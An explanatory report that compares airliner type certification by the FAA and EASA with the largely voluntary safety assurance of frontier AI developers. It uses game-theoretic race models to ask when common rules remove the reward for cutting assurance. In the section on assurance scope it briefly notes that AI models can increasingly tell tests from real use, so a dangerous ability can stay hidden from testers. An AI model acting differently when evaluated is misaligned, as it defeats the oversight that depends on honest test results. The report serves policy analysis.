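# Uniform certification requirements and the pressure to cut safety assurance: aviation and frontier AI compared

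## What is assurance, and how can competition weaken it?

Assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that a product is acceptably safe. In civil aviation, the law requires it. Before a company can sell a new airliner, it must show a government authority that the design meets published safety standards. If the authority agrees, it certifies the design by issuing a type certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU, and the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) in China.

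Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has no type certificate. At the end of 2026 the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and xAI compete with them, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are some months behind. These companies set most of their assurance duties themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law.

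Assurance takes time and money in both industries, and a company that does less of it than its rivals may be able to sell sooner or at a lower price. This report compares the two industries to examine whether a common requirement can remove that advantage.

### Doing the work, showing it and having someone check it

Engineers who fit a fire-suppression system in an airliner's cargo hold are doing safety work. When they discharge the system in flight and record how much extinguishing gas reaches each part of the hold, they are showing that it works. An engineer from the aviation authority who studies the record, or asks for another test, is checking their evidence. AI development involves the same three activities. A developer trains a model to refuse help with biological weapons, then measures how often it still refuses when someone tries hard to get around its refusals. An outside tester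 may repeat the attempt using their own methods.

Standards bodies distinguish between the first two activities. *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a draft ISO/IEC/IEEE international standard on the vocabulary of assurance, takes as its basic unit a claim about a system, backed by argument and evidence, and treats achieving the claim as a separate task from showing that it has been achieved. NIST's *security assurance*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be met. A product can therefore be safe without any evidence to prove it. A company that cuts assurance sells a product whose risk nobody has properly measured, possibly not even the company, though the product is not necessarily dangerous.

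The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists developers, the firms that deploy AI systems and independent providers as possible assurers. Independent providers often struggle to get information because the firms they examine worry about confidentiality or put delivery first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor must take on trust. The auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies at the lowest level and can rule out material deception by the company at the highest. The paper places the best current practice in AI at the lowest level and judges the top two not yet feasible. Outside checks have still been useful. The paper cites pre-release tests in which the British and American government AI institutes found problems that the developers then fixed.

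Outside checking of AI developers is set to increase in the United States, but it will be voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described the outcome as continued self-regulation. In December the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The accord behind that deadline is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

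### What assurance can cover

Two companies can both truthfully say that they test their products for safety, yet do very different amounts of work. They differ in assurance scope, meaning which products, hazards and stages of development the work covers, how deeply it covers them, and who checks it.

Regulations fix much of the scope of assurance for an airliner, while the main document for a frontier model is usually the developer's safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. METR, a research group that tests AI models, helped introduce the idea of such policies in 2023. Its report *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had one.

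| Part of the scope | Aircraft example | Frontier AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Products | A new design needs a full showing of safety; a changed version of an old design may need one only for the parts that changed | A company may test only the models it sells, or also those that its own staff use internally |
| Hazards | Bird strikes, lightning, ice on the wings | Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation; Meta's covers cyber, chemical and biological risks only, in METR's comparison |
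| Stages | Design, then the manufacture of each aircraft, then years of service | OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release at one level of capability, and during development at a higher one |
| Depth | Engineers can calculate a wing's strength, or load a full-size wing to one and a half times the greatest load expected in service | Testers can put plain questions to a model, or give it tools and many attempts to bring out everything it can do |
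| Independence of the checker | An FAA engineer makes the finding, or a manufacturer's employee makes it on the FAA's behalf | The developer's staff run the tests, or an outside auditor does so with access to confidential material |

The twelve policies differed widely in December 2025. All of them included some safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set thresholds of dangerous capability, nine said when or how often testing would happen, and eight named conditions under which the company would halt development. Only seven committed the company to tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities. This gap is serious because a test done with little effort makes a model look weaker than it is. Bengio and colleagues add that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can stay hidden even from a tester who is trying to find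 it. Aircraft engineers do not face this problem. METR's counts cover written commitments and do not measure how much work each company did.

### Three ways to save on assurance

A company that wants to spend less can skip work its rules require, narrow the scope of the work, or change the threshold that triggers it.

Skipping required work is the crudest way to cut assurance and the easiest to catch when an authority is waiting for the results. An aircraft manufacturer that never ran the cargo-fire test has no report to submit. With AI, a missing document may be the only evidence outsiders have. TechCrunch reported in April 2025, in an article that Brundage and colleagues cite, that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Outsiders cannot tell from a missing report alone whether a company skipped a required step or decided that its rules did not cover the model.

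A company that narrows the scope of its assurance still runs tests and publishes results, but they cover fewer hazards or fewer versions of the product. An aircraft maker might argue that the old wiring analysis still applies to a new cabin layout. An AI developer might test a model as a chatbot and sell it as an agent that can operate a computer. Either decision could be sound, but it could also be made to meet a deadline. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a release can go ahead on time.

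Thresholds work differently, because a product below the threshold is exempt from the requirement. For airliners with more than 44 passenger seats, American and European rules require the manufacturer to show that everyone can get out within 90 seconds. A manufacturer can avoid that demonstration by designing a 44-seat aircraft, but it cannot then fit 60 seats and remain exempt.

An AI developer can do something very similar under its own framework. OpenAI's policy, as METR excerpted it, sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at "meaningful" help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Whether a model crosses that threshold depends heavily on how "meaningful" is interpreted and on the baseline year. If a company instead compared its model with whatever rivals already offered, the same model could drop below the threshold without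 any change in what it can do. Some frameworks also contain competitor clauses, which make a company's safeguards depend on what rivals do. Revisions are frequent too. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework in February 2026, two more versions in April, another in May and version 3.4 after that. These revisions show that the company bound by a framework can also rewrite it, but they are not evidence of weakening, since a new version may be stricter than the last.

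### Why buyers often cannot see the difference

Customers often cannot see how much assurance stands behind a product, so they cannot choose to pay more for the careful version, and a company may be able to cut corners without losing sales. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that consumers have no direct way to evaluate the safety of aviation software and will have the same trouble with complex AI models. A passenger sees only the cabin, and an office that subscribes to an AI model sees only its answers, nearly all of which would look the same if the developer had skipped half the tests.

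Akerlof's *The Market for Lemons* (1970) describes this problem in the used-car market, where the seller knows whether a car is good and the buyer knows only the odds that it is. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) simplifies the idea to a good sold in two qualities, high and low, that buyers cannot tell apart.

Suppose, for illustration, that buyers would pay 100 for a well-assured product and 70 for a poorly assured one, and that the extra assurance costs the seller 20. If buyers can tell the products apart, the careful seller keeps 80 and the careless one 70, so the extra assurance is profitable. If buyers know only that half the products are well assured, they will pay the average, 85, for either kind. The careful seller then keeps 65 and the careless one 85. Some careful sellers give up the extra work, average quality falls, and the price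 drops towards 70, where a seller who still pays for assurance keeps 50. Brundage and colleagues expect much the same in frontier AI unless audits make quality visible, because less cautious developers can make similar claims at lower cost.

Experience corrects some of this, because customers learn from accidents and companies fear for their reputations. But serious failures may be rare, and Askell and colleagues argue that waiting for them is a poor way to learn when the harm could be irreversible. They add that the company may also misjudge how risky its system is, in which case it cannot give customers accurate information. Much of the harm, they note, may also fall on people who never bought the product, so even a well-informed customer has limited reason to pay to prevent it.

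Rivalry makes matters worse when being first is valuable. In the sequence Askell and colleagues describe, one company moves money from safety to speed and improves its chance of finishing first. The others see their chances fall and make the same cut to catch up. All of them end up roughly where they started in the race, with riskier products. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports an economic model in which each additional competitor shifts every firm's spending further towards speed. The argument depends on a real advantage to being first, and Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants sometimes do better. They also argue that drug companies, which have strong reasons to hurry, do not race to the bottom in the same way because regulation, liability and market pressure together make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them.

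### The same rule, the same cost and competitive neutrality

The natural remedy is a rule that is the same for every competitor, but "the same" can mean that one text applies to all of them, that compliance costs them all the same, or that none of them gains by doing less assurance than another. The third meaning is a narrow sense of competitive neutrality. The OECD's *Competitive Neutrality Toolkit* uses the term more broadly, for a level playing field in everything a state does as owner, regulator or participant in a market, and counts regulations that favour incumbents among the distortions.

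If every new aircraft design must go through a test campaign that costs €50 million, the cost per aircraft depends on how many the manufacturer sells. The campaign adds €100,000 to the cost of each aircraft for a larger company that sells 500 of its design, and €1 million for a smaller one that sells 50.

Suppose also that the rule leaves each manufacturer to decide whether its design counts as new. The smaller company calls its aircraft a modification of an older one and saves the whole €50 million. The larger company, whose aircraft differs from its predecessor by just as much, calls it new and runs the tests. Both companies are still under the same rule, but the smaller one has gained an advantage in money and time by skipping the tests. The larger company now has a reason to call its next design a modification too.

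If the authority decides what counts as new, bars any new design from sale until the tests are complete, and judges both aircraft consistently, neither company can gain by testing less. The requirement is then competitively neutral, even though the smaller manufacturer still pays ten times as much per aircraft.

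## When does a common requirement remove the reward for cutting assurance?

Whether a rule is competitively neutral depends on how much a company gains by cutting assurance and how much of that gain the rule removes. An example with invented numbers shows how to calculate both.

### Two developers in one market

Two AI developers share a market worth 100. Full assurance costs a company 20, and reduced assurance costs 5. If both do the same amount of assurance, each sells 50. If only one cuts assurance, it releases its product sooner and sells 70, leaving 30 for its rival. Accidents cost both companies money, because one company's accident makes customers wary of the other. The expected loss to each from accidents is 0 if neither cuts assurance, 12 if one does and 25 if both do.

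A company's payoff is its sales, minus the cost of its assurance, minus its expected accident loss:

| | Rival does full assurance | Rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Company does full assurance | 50 − 20 − 0 = 30 | 30 − 20 − 12 = −2 |
| Company cuts | 70 − 5 − 12 = 53 | 50 − 5 − 25 = 20 |

If the rival does the full work, a company earns 30 by doing the same and 53 by cutting, a difference of 23. If the rival cuts, the company loses 2 by doing the full work and earns 20 by cutting, a difference of 22. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by cutting whatever its rival does, so both cut and earn 20 each, although they would have earned 30 each if neither had.

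Most of the 23 gained by cutting assurance comes from the rival's customers. The company that cuts takes 20 in sales from its rival and saves 15 on assurance, then loses 12 to accidents. If cutting won no customers, the company would gain only 3. A subsidy that covered the whole extra cost of full assurance would not remove the reward for cutting, because the company would still gain 8.

These figures include the companies' own losses from an accident but not the harm to anyone else, so the total loss when both cut assurance could be far more than the 10 that each gives up. The companies in the example are also the same size, though a fixed cost of 20 would be a heavier burden on a smaller one. Each company chooses only once and cannot respond to the other's choice.

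### What a rule has to take away

Suppose a regulator now requires full assurance. If a company cuts assurance, the regulator catches it with probability *p* and fines it *F*, so the expected fine is *pF*. Against a careful rival, cutting earns 53 − *pF*, which is less than the 30 earned with full assurance once *pF* exceeds 23. Against a rival that cuts, *pF* only has to exceed 22. An expected fine above 23 therefore makes full assurance the better choice in both cases.

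If the regulator catches half of all cuts, the fine must exceed 46. If it catches one in ten, the fine must exceed 230, more than twice the value of the whole market. Any part of the fine that a company could not pay would do little to deter it. The threshold also assumes that the regulator never fines a careful company by mistake. If it does so with probability *w*, being careful only lowers the expected fine from *pF* to *wF*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *w*)*F* > 23.

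The regulator could impose a market access condition instead of a fine. This rule keeps a product out of a territory until it meets the requirement. If the territory makes up a share *m* of the market, a company that cuts alone sells 70(1 − *m*) and earns 53 − 70*m*. That falls below 30 once *m* exceeds 23/70, or about 33%. A regulator with authority over a third of the market can therefore make full assurance worthwhile for a company whose rival is careful, even if the rest of the market has no rules.

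A company that expects its rival to cut assurance needs a stronger incentive to comply. If both cut, both lose access to the closed territory, and each earns 20 − 50*m*. If customers there would rather go without than switch to the careful company, that company still earns −2, so *m* must exceed 44% for complying to earn more than cutting. If those customers do switch, the careful company's sales rise to 30 + 70*m*, and the threshold falls to about 18%.

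The 33% threshold also assumes that the regulator recognises every cut. If it recognises only a fraction *q* of them, the threshold applies to *q* times *m*. A regulator that controls the whole market must then recognise about a third of cuts, and one that controls half the market must recognise about two thirds. Requiring evidence before sale helps because the regulator can refuse a product without it, but the regulator can still mistake a shallow test for a thorough one. A developer might also do the full work only on the version it sells where the rule applies. And a government may be reluctant to hold back its own companies while foreign ones carry on, a worry that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent voiced about China in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

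### What companies know about one another

The example fixes the reward for cutting in advance. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which the reward depends on how capable the competitors are. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also feel "enmity" towards each other, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

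Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Teams are safer when µ is high, because skill then decides the race and cutting safety gives a team little advantage. They are less safe when enmity is high.

More surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity and µ = 2, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

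- 0% if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own
- 33% if each team knows only its own
- 42% if every team knows everyone's

A team that knows nothing about capabilities, including its own, must choose one safety level for every position it might be in. If a team knows it is weak, it has a reason to compensate by taking risks. When capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions until the rival no longer finds it worth competing, so a narrow lead is dangerous. Adding teams usually increases the danger too. When teams know nothing about capabilities, the risk rises from 0% with two teams to 60% with five.

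The ranking does not always hold, since public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low. The information in question is about who is ahead in capability, which a regulator does not have to reveal if it checks assurance work and keeps the results confidential.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information, because the firms in their model can respond to what they learn. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. If either firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Each firm can race at full speed or "pace" itself by keeping its capability level with safety.

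The outcome depends on the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes firms that race. Let α measure how strongly a firm's profit rises with its own capability, β how strongly it falls with its rival's capability, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of top development speed. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), mutual restraint cannot last, because either firm gains by racing. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, a firm does better to slow down for a while even against a rival that always races, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these values, either constant racing or mutual restraint can last. Both firms would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about alone.

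The middle range has a width of (1 − *g*)β, so it exists only because the firms take profit from each other. A rule can work more easily there than in the two-developer example, since it only has to make each firm confident that the other will hold back. Secrecy makes this harder, because a firm that hides a new model before deploying it can break the understanding and build a larger lead before its rival notices. In part of the middle range, pacing collapses once that delay passes a certain length.

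### Trust and retaliation

Askell and colleagues use the same kind of payoff table to identify what makes companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One factor is greater confidence that the rival will be careful. The others are changes to the payoffs in the example: a higher payoff when both companies are careful (30) or for being the only careful company (−2), and a lower payoff for cutting alone (53) or when both cut (20).

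In the original example, a company's confidence that its rival will be careful makes no difference, because cutting earns 23 more even when the rival is certain to be careful. That confidence begins to matter once a rule changes the payoffs. Suppose a regulator closes 40% of the market to companies that cut, and customers there do not switch. If the rival is careful, being careful now earns 30 and cutting earns 25. If the rival cuts, being careful earns −2 and cutting earns 0. A company therefore does better on average by being careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above 2 in 7, or about 29%. Even a rule too weak to guarantee compliance can thus make a company's decision depend on its confidence in its rival.

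Askell and colleagues add that repeated dealings make cooperation easier, because a company that cuts assurance now can expect retaliation later. Their examples of self-regulation suggest that an outside authority still matters. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the American nuclear industry inspects its own plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. They write that this may be because a government regulator backs the nuclear scheme and can impose real sanctions.

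Retaliation can also spread bad behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race and based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study in which language models played a game of this type, gives the rules. A safe move advances a player by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. An unsafe move always gains the player more in that round, but it adds to the player's chance of losing everything at the end. Players in a laboratory risk far less than a company does, so the experiment is better evidence that people react to falling behind than of how strongly companies would react.

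### When a rule helps and when it does harm

A rule can make matters worse if the risk it guards against is small. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones. An unsafe developer has a probability *r* of suffering a setback and losing everything. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most, and the model tracks which one spreads.

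In a short race for a very large prize, developers are better off as a group if all of them are safe whenever *r* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. Safe behaviour spreads by itself only when *r* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%:

| Chance of a setback | Best for developers as a group | What spreads without a rule | Effect of a rule requiring safety |
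|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development | Harmful, because it slows useful work |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development | Little or none |

A rule helps over a wider range when there are more than two teams, because a single unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. But Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' own average payoff. If they also counted harm to the public, safe development would be better for society at lower levels of risk, and a rule would help in some cases where the table marks it as harmful.

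The model also shows why some penalties fail. An inspector may catch an unsafe developer in any round, and the developer then loses its income from that round. In a short race, this penalty changes neither threshold, even if the developer also loses its income from every later round, because the final prize is much larger than the income from the rounds. To deter an unsafe developer, the authority has to put the prize at risk, as it does when it can close the market.

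In a long race, where the prize is distant and regular income matters more, monitoring works much better, but safe developers tend to do well even without it. Han and colleagues find that heavy monitoring can hold back useful innovation where the risk is low.

Competition can also make companies release too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it privately first. Releasing early wins a larger market share, but it also shows the rival whether the technology is safe, especially if the two systems are similar. The paper compares the firms' choices with those that would maximize their combined earnings. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early, to waiting too long for each other to take the risk, to both holding back when they should. The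 model assumes that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe system, which would not be true of an AI system whose weights anyone can download.

Choi and colleagues propose making firms liable for harm in proportion to the share of benefits they keep. If customers gain as much from a product as the firm earns in profit, the firm should bear half of the harm. This aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm may still want to release first. Choi and colleagues argue that direct regulation may be justified where policymakers cannot reduce the advantage of being first.

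### Rules on safety that leave speed free

A rule that binds every company equally can still leave them free to compete in ways that add to the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs that divide their computing power between research, safety and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Each lab chooses how much to put into research, and the one that gets ahead is more likely to win a commercial prize.

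In Gan's main scenario, racing labs put 50% of their computing power into research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set to maximise the labs' joint value, reduces that chance to 6%. If only one lab keeps to that limit, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Restraint by one lab achieves about 27% of what the common limit does.

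Gan then raises the share of computing power that every lab must use for safety from 5% to 25%, without limiting research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but the labs race harder and raise research to 75% of their computing power. When Gan keeps the 25% safety requirement and also sets the same limit on every lab's research, the chance of catastrophe is 4%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits without limiting speed, may reduce risk but will not slow the race.

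The reason is similar to the one in the two-developer example, where most of the reward came from customers taken from the rival. In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the model's measure of total hazard by at least 8.3 points, and competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of those points. The labs together would accept the same delay for a reduction of just 0.25 points.

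None of this measures how hard real labs race. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the model would produce 50% research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common limit reduces it to 4%, a much smaller gain. The labs in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole period and cannot react to each other. That may help explain why they race at a level of risk that would make Fudenberg and Koh's firms hold back.

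Companies may race to build a technology even when they expect success to leave them worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms competing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work. It finds that the firms keep racing despite this expectation when the market is above a certain size.

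The stage at which a rule applies is therefore critical for assurance. In Gan's model, the danger arises while labs develop and run more capable systems, whether or not they sell them. A requirement that applied only when a system is sold would not address much of that danger.

### When safety wins customers

The main objection to this argument is that safety can be a selling point. If customers prefer the careful company, cutting assurance loses sales, and the companies may not need a rule. In the two-developer example, a company that cuts alone earns its sales minus 17, so cutting against a careful rival no longer pays once those sales fall below 47. The careful company therefore only needs to win slightly more than 53 of the 100 in total sales.

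Tsoy (2026) formalises this argument in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One AI provider supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency can pay for extra safety training, which lowers its costs and helps it take business from its rivals. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

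The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety because its work benefits every agency, but its fees recover only part of that value. It may therefore invest too little. This is a concern for frontier AI, where a few developers supply models that thousands of other companies build on. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard raises investment, though one that is too strict could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and considers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks.

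Buyers' demand for safety can remove the reward for cutting assurance without a rule if buyers can tell which product is safer before much harm occurs, care enough to switch, and bear most of the harm themselves. Legal liability can replace the last condition by making the company pay for harm to others. In the example, a company no longer gains from being the only one to cut assurance if its expected accident loss rises from 12 to more than 35 and it has the money to pay.

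*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that patients and doctors strongly prefer medicines with a proven safety record, which suggests that customers can reward safety. But much of the proof that patients rely on exists because the law requires drug companies to test their products extensively before regulators will approve them.

How well the argument works for AI depends on the hazard. A business whose chatbot keeps giving customers wrong answers will notice and can change supplier. But if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the developer's other customers may have had no reason to leave before it happened.

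## Do competing aircraft makers really bear the same certification burden?

Boeing and Airbus, the two largest airliner manufacturers, both need type certification for their aircraft to access the US and European markets. This requirement makes them do equal safety assurance work only if they must produce similar evidence and the authorities examine it with similar care.

### From application to certificate

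The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the American and European certification processes after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Its *Aircraft Certification* (2022) describes nearly the same steps in both processes, which typically take several years.

The manufacturer presents its design to the authority and applies for a type certificate. It then normally has five years to complete certification, although it can ask for more time. The date of application usually determines which edition of the safety standards the aircraft must meet, so without a time limit, a company could apply early and keep using old standards indefinitely.

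The manufacturer and the authority next agree on the certification basis, which is the full list of requirements for that design. Most come from published standards. If the aircraft has a novel feature that the standards do not cover adequately, the authority writes special conditions for it. The authority may also accept a different solution that gives an equivalent level of safety, or exempt the design from a requirement.

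They also agree on a means of compliance (an acceptable way to meet the requirement) for each requirement, and on the evidence the manufacturer will produce. For a rule on bird strikes, engineers might calculate the damage to the tail and then check the result by firing a dead bird at a full-size tail section. Settling this early reduces the risk that the authority will reject completed tests because it wanted a different kind of evidence.

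The manufacturer's engineers then do the calculations, laboratory work, ground tests and flight tests. For each requirement, an authorised engineer examines the results and decides whether the design complies, a decision regulators call a finding of compliance. Once the findings are complete, the manufacturer formally declares that the aircraft meets its certification basis, and the authority reviews the package before issuing the certificate.

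After airlines start flying the aircraft, the manufacturer must still report serious failures, and European law also requires it to have a system for collecting and analysing safety problems in service. If an authority finds an unsafe condition, it can order a correction to every aircraft of that type.

### Shared standards

The American design standards for airliners are in Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, and the European ones are in CS-25. The two use similar numbering, but their requirements sometimes differ. Section 25.631 covers bird strikes in both. The FAA requires that an aircraft can keep flying and land safely after an 8-pound bird hits its tail, while EASA requires the same after a 4-pound bird hits any part of the aircraft.

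Each authority keeps a list of such differences. GAO reports that the FAA compared 419 sections of its regulations with EASA's and found 48 American requirements that EASA did not have. EASA's comparison, which used different editions of the regulations, found 63 European requirements missing from the American rules. Under one of them, manufacturers must establish how vulnerable an aircraft is to volcanic ash.

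Counting these gaps overstates their importance, because Boeing and Airbus both told GAO that they design to whichever requirement is stricter. Both sell on both continents, so neither would gain much from a lenient rule at home. A manufacturer that sold only in its home market would have less reason to design to the stricter requirement.

American and European regulators accept the same software standard as a means of compliance. RTCA, an American standards body, publishes it as DO-178C, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes it as ED-12C. The amount of work depends on the worst effect a software failure could have. If a failure could be catastrophic, the software is Level A and the developer must meet 71 objectives, such as tracing every requirement through to the code and the tests. If a failure could have only minor effects, the software is Level D and the developer must meet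 26 objectives.

Two companies with equally critical flight-control software face the same list of objectives. But the manufacturer carries out the safety assessment that sets the software's level. If a company underrates the severity of a failure, it has less work to do, unless the authority notices and corrects the rating.

The authorities are still bringing their rules closer together. In June 2026, the FAA proposed changes to Part 25 that would reduce the number of exemptions, special conditions and equivalent-safety findings. The proposal copies some European requirements, Shepardson reported for Reuters. The FAA expects certification to become faster and cheaper with no loss of safety. Having fewer exemptions and special conditions could also make treatment more equal, because an authority negotiates each one for a particular design and competitors may get different terms.

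### Who makes the findings

Neither authority has enough engineers to make every finding itself. Both depend on the manufacturer's staff, but they organise this differently.

In the United States, the FAA is legally responsible for all findings but delegates most of them. An approved manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees who make findings on the FAA's behalf. To get approval, the company must show that these employees are qualified and that the rest of the company will not interfere with their work. It must also write a procedures manual for the FAA to approve.

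The FAA then decides, project by project, which findings to delegate. It considers how dangerous a failure of each system would be, how experienced the company's unit is, and whether the FAA itself has enough staff. The manufacturer's design engineers first rate each system's risk. FAA staff then review brief descriptions of the systems rated low-risk and can raise a rating. For airliners, the FAA has typically delegated 90% or more of the findings.

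Congress has encouraged the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees and consultants, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021). In 2018, Congress instructed the FAA to delegate everything in a company's approved manual unless safety and the public interest required limits. It repealed that instruction in December 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA must now check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating work on critical features.

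In Europe, the manufacturer makes all the findings in its own name, under EASA's supervision. EASA approves a "Design Organisation", which takes in every part of the company that contributes to the design. The American unit covers only the delegated compliance work. GAO found several other differences:

| | FAA | EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on a finding made by the company | One, from an authorised engineer | Two, from the design engineer and then from a verification engineer |
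| Checking one's own design work | Allowed, though Boeing says its staff do not do it | Forbidden |
| Authority's final review | Checks that the package is complete and looks at high-risk findings, usually without an independent review of the technical basis | Examines the technical basis of a sample of high-risk findings |
| Scope of audits | The delegated compliance work | The compliance work and the way the company made its design decisions |
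| If the company loses its approval | It can continue, with FAA staff or individually appointed engineers making the findings | It must stop design and certification work |

The difference in audit scope could matter most to a company looking for ways to save on assurance. FAA officials told GAO that they expect design engineers to disclose everything relevant about a system and any changes to it, but the manufacturer largely decides what the engineers share, and the FAA does not verify it. An auditor who sees only the compliance work could miss a problem that the designers never passed on.

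Boeing's authorised engineers report to managers inside the special unit when they make findings, but they also do design work, under the same managers and deadlines as other designers. Airbus told GAO that its verification engineers do no design work, although EASA would allow it on systems they do not check.

GAO's evidence is thinner for Europe than for the United States. It reviewed American laws and FAA documents, and interviewed officials from the FAA, Boeing, Airbus, an industry association and the Canadian and Brazilian authorities. EASA answered questions in writing. GAO relied on EASA's account of European law and did not confirm how EASA's oversight of design organisations works in practice.

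It also studied policies and procedures, and stated that it could not judge whether the two processes led to an appreciable difference in safety. It did not measure how many hours of work each process takes. The comparison therefore supports the claim that EASA examines manufacturers' work more deeply, but it cannot show that European aircraft are safer as a result or that Boeing saves money.

The FAA has since moved towards closer scrutiny. In February 2022 it expanded its use of boards of independent specialists to review new designs. A proposed rule (FAA, 2024) would require airliner manufacturers to disclose certain safety-critical information and to keep doing so after certification. It would also require every applicant for a type certificate to submit a certification plan.

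### New designs and changed ones

The burden differs much more between a new aircraft and a derivative, which is a changed version of a design that already has a certificate. Manufacturers often prefer derivatives. The U.S. Department of Transportation said it issued its original changed product rule in 2000 because of the trend towards fewer new designs and more repeated changes to old ones. Europe has an equivalent rule.

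The rule's aim, as the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026) puts it, is to apply the latest requirements "to the greatest extent practicable". How much of the aircraft must meet them depends on how the FAA classifies the change:

| Classification | Test | Standards that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | The change is so extensive that the authority must investigate substantially the whole design again | The company needs a new type certificate, and the whole aircraft must meet current standards |
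| Significant | The general configuration, the principles of construction or the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold | The changed parts, and any areas they affect, must meet current standards; the rest can keep older ones |
| Not significant | The change is smaller than this | The changed parts can also keep older standards |

Even when a change is significant, the manufacturer can ask for an exception if meeting a newer standard would be impractical or would add little to safety. Letting existing products, or their unchanged parts, follow older rules is called grandfathering.

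There are good reasons to let manufacturers certify a new aircraft as a change to an older design. The older design may have millions of hours of service behind it, evidence that an entirely new aircraft lacks. If every improvement meant certifying the whole aircraft again, a manufacturer might leave the old version unchanged. According to GAO, a special committee appointed by the US transportation secretary after the 737 MAX crashes concluded that the FAA examines changed designs through the same structured process as new ones. The committee thought the important question was whether the aircraft is as safe as practicable, whichever type of certificate it has. It also warned that old assumptions may become invalid when a company repeatedly adapts the same system.

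Grandfathering still gives a company with an old certificate an advantage that a newcomer cannot get. The 737 MAX derives from a design that the FAA certified in 1967, and its main rival, the Airbus A320neo, derives from one that European authorities certified in 1988. Bombardier's C Series, now the Airbus A220, competed with the smallest versions of both, but as a new design it had no older certificate to build on.

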